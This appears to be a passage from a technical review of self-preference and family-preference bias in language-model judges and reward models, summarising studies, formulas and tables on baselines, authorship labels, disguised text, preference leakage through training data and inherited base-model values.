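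Even the introduction's version is easy to misread. In the 50 rows, judges gave their own worse answers about 39% of the vote on average, roughly 5 points more than they gave other models' worse answers. The 89.6% says that most of the 39% had nothing to do with authorship. Much of that 39% was never good evidence of self-preference, however, because a judge that guessed would score 50%. The average also hides large differences between judges:

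| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Extra compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge questions | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
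| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The first row confirms that the smallest Qwen model was guessing. On the knowledge questions, the remaining self-preference rose with each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points to 19.3. The baseline therefore removes most of the apparent bias of weak judges but leaves a substantial amount in some of the strongest. Of the 54 tests, two or three would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance, far fewer than the 28 that did.

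The last row does not show that GPT-4 disfavours its own text. The substitutes for its summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. A substitute only had to lose to the same reference, so it could have lost by much less than GPT-4's summary did. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that matching is harder on subjective tasks like this one.

A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because the other model reached a different wrong answer. If it chose option C on a multiple-choice question, for example, it will probably favour an argument for C over one for D. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by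 8. The other eight judges were at or below zero. For those three large models, at least, something in the text other than the final answer affected the judgement.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges stick with fewer of their own mistakes when they reason at length before the verdict, but the results were mixed after Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the baseline. Reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference on the knowledge questions from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5-14B's self-preference in mathematics rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

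### Comparisons with expert ratings

A different approach is to let people decide how good the answers are. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from trained annotators on 5,364 answers by nine models, and had the same nine models rate them as well. They then estimated how much higher a judge scores its own answers than others with the same human rating. Their statistical model is, in simplified form:

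judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + γ × (1 if the answer is its own, otherwise 0)

β measures how closely a judge follows the human scores, the usual level reflects how strict or lenient the judge is, and γ measures its self-preference. The full model also has a term for answers by related models. For example, if β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't.

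GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The effects were small, around 0.02, with most average scores between 0.9 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so an effect this small could change which of them ranked higher.

Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the effect. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. If their ratings miss some of what makes a strong model's answers better, the formula will count the difference as self-preference. Replacing the human ratings with scores from unrelated models gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely, though models could share a blind spot too.

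### Newer judges and the medical study

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 mostly newer models on 100 open-ended tasks. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer on a ten-point scale, and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted the rate at which it picked an arbitrarily designated answer in pairs by other models.

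Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, at +31 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at −23. The baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, but it can't correct for a preference for a certain kind of answer. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will pick its own more often. In pairs by other models, the chosen answer is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer, so this preference averages out and the baseline doesn't capture it.

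*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), gives the strongest evidence of self-preference in current models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to a clinical search tool. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

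Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2. All eight judges had a positive bias, and the average was 1.22 places:

| Judge | Share of rivals it ranked below itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 |
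| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The raw win rate in the middle column is misleading because it can both understate and overstate bias. The two Qwen models usually ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges ranked them. Claude Opus 5 put itself first almost every time, and the other judges mostly agreed that its answers were the best. Its bias of 0.97 looks modest, but the figures imply that the other judges placed its answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have been higher than about 1.0. GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown a larger bias, and it placed its own answers at about 1.7 when the other judges placed them at 4.7. A benchmark with Sol as its only judge would therefore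 have moved Sol from the middle of the field to near the top.

The overall effect also appears in a calculation that doesn't treat the other judges as correct. Every model is both a judge and a contestant, so if the judges agreed on the order and had no self-preference, they would place their own answers at 4.5 on average, the middle of eight places. They placed them at 3.4.

This doesn't establish that authorship itself is the cause. Each model may write and grade by its own standard of a good medical answer. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their comparison with physicians' ratings, so some judges may be right to rank their own answers higher than the panel does. The preference also appeared in 200 simulated consultations, where it was 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation, and it did not shrink when the judges ranked answers without a rubric.

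On a subset of 200 questions, the judges also saw the name of the model behind each answer, and their bias towards their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The bias should have grown if they favoured their own answers because they knew who had written them. This result fits poorly with the 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the names when these were swapped, although the models and tasks were very different.

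*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, reports that models checking answers one at a time also accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers. On average, the difference was larger when the answer was wrong.

### Corrections to a model's own drafts

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no sign that judges resist corrections to their own work, as one might expect if they overrate it. They used IFEval, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts. The program picked out drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one without breaking another rule.

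The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation, without being told who had written the draft. Over 85 drafts, the models judging their own drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the models judging their own drafts were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept corrections. Of the 39 reasons they gave for rejecting a correction, 38 concerned a flaw in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme, and one was a preference for the original.

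The comparison could hide a real effect because the gap depends heavily on how strict the comparison model was. Rejection rates were between 14% and 18% for all four authors, but between 9% and 44% for the models they were compared with. For GPT-4o mini, which faced the most lenient comparison models, the gap was +4.9 points in the direction of self-preference, though with only 34 drafts this could easily be chance. Guey and Bougault suggest that future work have every other model judge each draft, which would remove most of this problem.

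The null result could be correct without contradicting the medical study. It came from weaker, mostly older models, and Roytburg and colleagues found that the remaining self-preference was largest in strong models. The task was also easier to judge, because checking whether a text is all in capitals leaves much less room for taste than ranking eight medical answers.

The two studies also gave the judge different choices. In the medical study, the judge compared its own answer with answers written entirely by other models. In the correction study, the edit changed only a few words, so the judge was choosing between two versions of mostly its own text. A preference for its own style would not lead it to choose the uncorrected version. This explanation also fits the experiment with visible names, where the judges' preference also hardly depended on being told who the author was. If style drives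 the preference, a judge should also favour other models that write the way it does.

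## Judges that favour related models and familiar text

Other models in a judge's family are the most likely to write the way it does. Family preference is the extra support a judge gives to these models' answers, beyond what unrelated judges give the same answers. Barring each model from grading itself doesn't prevent family preference, because the judge is grading other models' text.

### Four families and 9,312 judgements

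In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference in four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied an answer to each of 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

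The winner of a comparison gets one point, and a tie gives each answer half a point. Judge j's support for family c, written P(j, c), is the average of family c's points over the prompts and both orders. Each family appears in three of the six pairs, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 6/3, or 2.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three:

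row difference = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other families c

By this measure the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, at +0.160, and the Yi judge looks neutral, at −0.004. But the other judges also gave Qwen's answers the most support and Yi's the least. A fair judge will get a high row difference if its family writes good answers, and a biased judge can get a low one if its family writes weak answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

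column difference = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges j

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row difference | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Qwen and Yi turn out to have the same column difference. To see why, write the support as

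P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is how much better than average family c's answers do with all four judges, and γ_jc is the extra support they get from judge j in particular. The b terms add up to zero over the four families, and the γ terms add up to zero along every row and every column. If one of four numbers lies d above their average, the other three lie d/3 below it on average, so the gap between them is 4/3 × d. The row difference is therefore 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), and the column difference is 4/3 × γ_ff. For Qwen, b is 0.063 and γ is 0.057. For Yi, b is −0.060 and γ is again 0.057. The row difference mixes the two, while the column difference leaves out b.

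Both measures average 6.7 percentage points across the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4) because the b terms cancel. The correction changes which families look biased but not the overall size of the effect.

*Re-Search* (2026), a study of a question-asking game between models, shows the same distinction in a single judge. A Qwen judge ranked its own family last but rated it higher than the other two judges did. However, the judges were mostly rating their own output.

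Other judges' biases also affect the column difference, because any support a judge adds to its own family reduces its support for the others. Suppose that all four families are equally good, that three judges each give 0.56 to their own family and 0.48 to every other, and that the fourth judge gives 0.50 to every family. The fourth family still gets a column difference of +0.02, although its judge has no preference. Much of Llama's +0.034, with a confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.060, could come from the other judges favouring their own families.

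### How solid the 6.7 points are

The judges in this experiment picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Awuni and colleagues score such a pair as a tie, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any family preference on that pair. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs with a consistent winner, but this isn't a better estimate, because those pairs are a selected set to which Qwen contributed many more than Gemma. The lift also depends on which judges are on the panel, and it falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

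Awuni and colleagues then checked whether real differences in quality could explain the lift. Two annotators who didn't know which models had written the answers labelled 400 pairs and agreed on 266. Of these, 248 had verdicts from all four judges. On this subset, the coefficient for a shared family was 0.370 without the human label in the statistical model and 0.382 with it. A coefficient of 0.370 means a shared family multiplies the odds of support by about 1.45.

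The study's design almost guaranteed this result, so it is weak confirmation. Each pair of answers went to one judge related to the first answer, one related to the second, and two related to neither. Judges were therefore related to the better answer as often as to the worse one, and adjusting for a measure of quality that is the same for every judge could hardly have removed the effect. The human labels would be more useful for checking whether the related judge or the unrelated ones came closer to human opinion, which the study doesn't report. A positive lift establishes that judges' preferences differ by model family, but the related judge could still be the one that is right.

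A repeat with the models' weights at higher precision gave almost the same lift, 6.6 points. The repeat used the smaller model of each family as the judge, while the main run used the larger one. Both runs used the same answers. If models of either size wrote those answers, some judges in one of the runs were probably grading their own text, although the study states that none did.

### Evidence from other judges

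The medical study by Ansari and colleagues suggests that current models also show family preference. On average, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it can't be read as family preference alone.

The published averages allow a rough separation of a model's preference for its own answers from its relative's preference for them, if the family average gives its two judges equal weight. Let x be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let y be how many places higher the other model in its family ranks that answer than those judges do. Then (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure of 1.22 compares the model with seven other judges, one of which is its relative, so x − y/7 = 1.22.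 Solving the two equations gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2, so on average the relative favoured an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it. A shared style or a shared standard would produce this result, which would be hard to explain if each model simply recognised its own work.

Not every model family shows this bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, whose statistical model has a separate term for related models, found that GPT and Claude judges scored answers from related models higher than human ratings justified. Llama and Mistral judges didn't, which fits Llama's small lift in the newer study.

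*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that maintains software documentation. A judge from the agent's model family and a panel of three unrelated judges graded the same items. In 192 comparisons of usefulness, only the panel preferred the agent's version 48 times, and only the related judge preferred it 4 times. In 35 comparisons of answers before and after the agent's repairs, the related judge chose the repaired answer 30 times and the panel chose it 25 times. Comparing one judge with one panel can't separate family preference from the quirks of a single model.

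The clearest null result comes from a task with an answer key. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then decided whether each review had caught each planted error. Eight of the reviewing systems ran on models from just one of these companies. For each of those, Zubeldia and colleagues calculated

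difference = detections credited by the related judge − average credited by the other two

A preference for related models would make this figure positive. It averaged −1.4 percentage points on astrophysics papers (95% confidence interval −2.4 to −0.4) and −0.2 on machine-learning papers (−1.0 to +0.7). Adjusting for how generously each judge scored overall hardly changed either average.

The task gave judges little scope to favour related models, because each judge had a list of the planted errors. Their votes correlated at 0.90 or higher. When a similar panel had to decide without a list whether criticisms of the unaltered papers were justified, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58. Family preference is more likely to affect judgements made without such a list, which include most grading of open-ended answers.

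### Predictable text

One explanation for family preference is that judges favour text they find predictable. A language model gives a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the text before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole passage:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

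Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025, first released in 2024) tested this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 33,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often the judge and the people chose each one. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added afterwards.

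For the same four models, it made little difference whether the predictable answer was the judge's own. Each judge's own text was also more predictable to it on average. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may be a by-product of a preference for familiar text. The same reasoning would apply to text by models related to the judge. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the judges they measured.

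Awuni and colleagues extended the test to model families. The average log probability per token was −0.69 when the judge and the model that wrote the answer were from the same family and −1.38 when they weren't, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. The researchers then added the difference in predictability between the two answers to their statistical model. This reduced the coefficient for a shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, so a shared family multiplied the odds of support by about 1.12 instead of 1.35.

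This doesn't mean that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Adding a variable to this kind of model can change an existing variable's coefficient even if the two have no causal connection. Predictability and high scores may also share a cause. For example, if the judge and a related model both learned from training data to open answers with a short summary, the judge would find such an answer predictable and rate it highly, but making an answer predictable in some other way wouldn't raise its score. Predictability may also correlate with qualities the judge is right to reward, such as clear wording.

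The measurement also covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies how predictable answers are while keeping their quality fixed. Until then, a large gap in predictability between answers from related and unrelated models is best treated as a warning sign. Developers can check for this gap only if they can see the judge's token probabilities.

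### Authorship labels

If judges' preferences depend on wording, they should disappear when the models being judged write none of the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten current models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose 20 sentences and repeated the task 30 times, and all ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7. No model wrote any of the text the judges saw, but the choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

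Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Chae and colleagues then controlled for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With these adjustments, the average advantage was 0.003 points.

Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own choices should have been the most familiar to it. Their argument is fair for familiar ideas but weaker for familiar wording. They didn't measure perplexity, and since no model had written the sentences, there is no particular reason to expect that the ones a judge selected were more predictable to it. Wataoka and colleagues would have predicted that the preference would disappear when the model's own wording was removed.

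Labels had a much clearer effect. In a second experiment, the judges scored selections labelled either "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Identical selections scored 0.43 points higher under the first label, whatever their true source. All ten judges showed a gap in this direction. Compared with unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for those credited to another model. When the judges scored research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

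This seems to contradict the medical study, where showing model names slightly reduced self-preference, but the labels were different. "Your own" identifies the judge as the author, whereas a product name does so only if the judge recognises the name as its own, and the name also carries a reputation. The effect of names may also vary with model size. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Koo and colleagues (2024) in which real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones.

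Hiding authorship is still worth doing because it takes little effort and removes the shift that Chae and colleagues measured. It matters most when a system would otherwise tell a model that the draft it is reviewing is its own. But it can't remove a preference that arises even when the judge isn't told who wrote the text, as happened in the medical study.

### Disguised authorship

A more ambitious approach is to disguise the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and the judge chose between the two answers again.

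Even this small edit made judges more likely to pick the correct answer. The rate rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2. Human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and edited answers, so damage to the text probably doesn't explain the change.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to judges no longer recognising their own writing. Their recognition figures fit this explanation only loosely. Mistral Small identified its own answers 8.3% of the time before the edit and 7.1% after, yet it improved more than Kimi K2, whose rate fell from 67.0% to 65.9%. An edit could also work by making the text less predictable, even if the judge never recognised the text as its own.

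Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style were the whole cause of the preference, this should have reduced it even more. Instead, judges became more likely to stick with their own wrong answers. Their explanation is that when the styles match, a judge chooses the answer it agrees with. A judge that had misunderstood the passage may also have weakened the correct argument while rewriting it.

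A further experiment suggests that style and belief both affect a judge's choice. Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, pairing the correct option with reasoning written by the judge and the judge's own wrong option with the other model's reasoning. The three strongest judges moved towards the correct option, while the weaker ones moved away from it.

Much of the original preference may have come from judges misreading the passage rather than from authorship, and changing the wording can't correct a misreading. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that remained when Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to this reading task. Nothing remained for two smaller judges.

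Disguising answers therefore has a limit that hiding names doesn't. It can weaken a judge's preference for familiar wording, but the judge still has to rely on its own beliefs about what is correct, and related models will share some of its mistaken ones. Mahbub and Feng also had judges choose between answers by two other models, and the synonyms changed those verdicts less than the ones on the judge's own answers. They didn't report separate results for related models, so it is still unknown whether synonyms would also reduce the advantage those models get.

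## Preferences inherited through training data and base models

A model can pick up a judge's habits from the text it is trained on, even if the model and the judge come from different developers. A small model trained on answers by GPT-4o will tend to write like GPT-4o, and a GPT-4o judge may score it higher for that reason. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

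Preference leakage involves three models. A data generator writes the training answers, a student learns from them, and a judge grades the student. The data generator and the judge can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers either trained it further to make the second model or used its outputs to train the second model.
- They belong to the same model family.

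Leakage occurs when a judge related to the student model scores the student's answers higher than an unrelated judge of similar ability would. The judges must be similar in ability because a weak judge will disagree with a strong one whether or not either is related to the student.

### Students graded by their teachers

Li and colleagues gave 30,000 prompts to three data generators (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. They did this with Mistral 7B and again with Qwen2.5-14B, using the raw pretrained version of each because instruction training might already have exposed it to other models' answers. They then compared the students in pairs on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The judges for each pair were the two generators whose answers the students had been trained on.

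Let a be a student's win rate according to its own teacher, and b its win rate according to the other teacher. Its share of the preference leakage score is

(a − m) / m, where m = (a + b) / 2

and the full score is the average for the two students. If a is 60% and b is 40%, then m is 50% and the result is 10/50, or 20%. Without ties, the rival's figures are also 60% and 40%, so the full score is 20% too. In one real case on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gave that student 36.8%. The two students' shares come to 19.9% and 16.9%, and the score is 18.4%.

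| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
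| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show almost no leakage, but either judge could still be biased. The score is zero whenever two judges agree, even if they agree because they share a bias. For example, if both gave GPT-4o's student 70% when human graders would have given it 50%, the score would be zero.

A high score doesn't identify the biased judge either. Suppose two students are equally good, one judge gives each of them 50%, and the other gives its own student 70%. The score is 21%, although only one judge is biased. Every large score in the table involves Gemini, which suggests that Gemini is biased, but it can't be the only source. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the experiment, its pairing with GPT-4o scored 10.4% with Mistral students and 11.7% with Qwen students.

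The exact figures also depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### How much of the preference gets through

Developers often mix text from several sources. Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with human-written answers or answers from many other models, keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose with the share of text from the teacher and did not disappear below any threshold.

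Smaller students generally showed more leakage, though the trend was uneven. Among Llama 3 students, the average score fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. Among Qwen2.5 students, the three-billion-parameter model scored highest (35.4%), even though it was not the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

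The training method made a larger difference. In one variant, the students first learned from human-written answers. The teachers then only picked the better of two existing answers, and the students trained on those choices. The average score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained to copy the teacher's text. When the students saw four of the teacher's answers in their prompts, without any training, the score was −2.7%. In these experiments, at least, a teacher passed on much more of its preference by writing answers than by choosing between them.

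Leakage also depended on how the data generator and the judge were related:

| Data generator's relationship to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older judges | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training answers for another Mistral model. The preference was almost as strong after this extra step. A developer's model could therefore pick up the judge's tendencies from text written by an apparently unrelated model.

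The last row is harder to interpret because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker than those in the other rows. A judge that guesses gives every student 50%, which pushes the score towards zero, so the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may partly reflect poor judging.

The models in the main experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues later added students from the newer Qwen3 line, which scored from 24% to 32%, but kept the same 2024 teachers and judges. Ansari and colleagues' medical study found that judges from 2026 still favour answers from related models, so leakage in current judges is likely, though the study did not measure it.

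Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT text an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which uses human votes. With about 40 models on both lists, a shift this small could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the student learned real quality

The score rises only when each judge rates its own student more favorably than the other judge does. This addresses the simplest version of an obvious objection, that GPT-4o's student deserves GPT-4o's high ratings because it learned to write good answers from a model that writes them. If that student were plainly better, both judges should prefer it, and the score would stay near zero.

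But each teacher may also have its own strengths. GPT-4o's student might have learned something valuable that Gemini underrates, in which case GPT-4o's higher score would be right. Deciding between the judges requires an outside standard, so Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. This suggests that Gemini, at least, favoured its students more than their quality justified, though a win rate from 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

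In a separate test, Qwen3-8B rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording while keeping the content, and Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. If the students had learned only better content, these edits should have made little difference. However, some of the drop may have occurred because an eight-billion-parameter model reduced real differences in quality while rewriting. Good formatting can also help a reader, so some of what the edits removed was relevant to quality.

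Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing, where grading depends more on taste. This pattern is also easier to explain if the judges are responding to style rather than correctness.

The judges' preference for their own students apparently didn't depend on recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, their accuracy was close to chance or below it. A small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore carried clear traces of their teachers, which a judge could respond to as familiar text without recognising the source.

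For the same reason, warning the judge may not help much. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on answer pairs with human labels, using a measure they call Error Bias:

Error Bias = share of the other model's deserved wins that the judge gave to the target − share of the target's deserved wins that the judge gave to the other model

GPT-4's measured bias started at 17.8. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial gave 18.3, and paraphrasing gave 18.7. Reasoning before the verdict lowered the bias to 15.6. The best method estimated the bias on similar held-out examples and corrected for it, which reduced it to 7.3.

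These figures may not measure leakage. The main text describes pairs that contain an answer by one of GPT-4's students, but according to the appendix, the opposing answer came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the judge was choosing between its own answer and its student's, and a bias towards the target would be ordinary self-preference.

### Values inherited from the base model

Judges also inherit preferences from their own training. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) describes two Llama judges that strongly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones. Further training reduced this preference, and human-written data reduced it most. Afterwards, the smaller judge chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time. The paper takes this to mean that the judge no longer had a systematic preference, but a judge that could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones would produce the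 same result.

Reward models are especially open to this kind of inheritance because developers build them from finished language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score a long list of possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then used word lists from psychology to sort the answers into agency (words about individual goals, such as "success") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love").

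Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

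These reward models came from several developers and differed in more than their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and training settings, so any remaining difference had to come from the base models.

With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. In a second dataset, Christian and colleagues varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data weakened the inherited difference, but substantially weakening it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even that many wasn't enough for a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma.

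Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its values, so ordinary training might need fewer pairs to remove the difference.

The difference was already present in the base models, including versions with no instruction training. To find the words that best separated two instruction-trained models, Christian and colleagues scored each possible answer by

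½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the score is 0.35 × 1.79, or 0.63. A stray symbol to which Gemma gives one chance in a billion and Llama one in a million has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its score is practically zero because neither model would ever use it.

In a comparison of the two small models on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 possible answers and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

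Neither value is a mistake. A preference among single words doesn't show how much the scores of full-length answers would change, but the experiment does show that reward models trained on identical labels can apply different standards. A developer who builds the reward model and the evaluated model from the same base may therefore give both the same values, and the match would then look like good performance.

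### Reward models and text from their own base

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank eight models' full-length answers to 977 prompts. (Tulu is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI developed from Llama.) Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result.

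The preference remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. Training on Tulu's preference data, which included answers by a Tulu model, also made reward models favour Tulu's answers more.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a less consistent pattern. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with a panel of nine others, then correlated this relative predictability with five reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.37.

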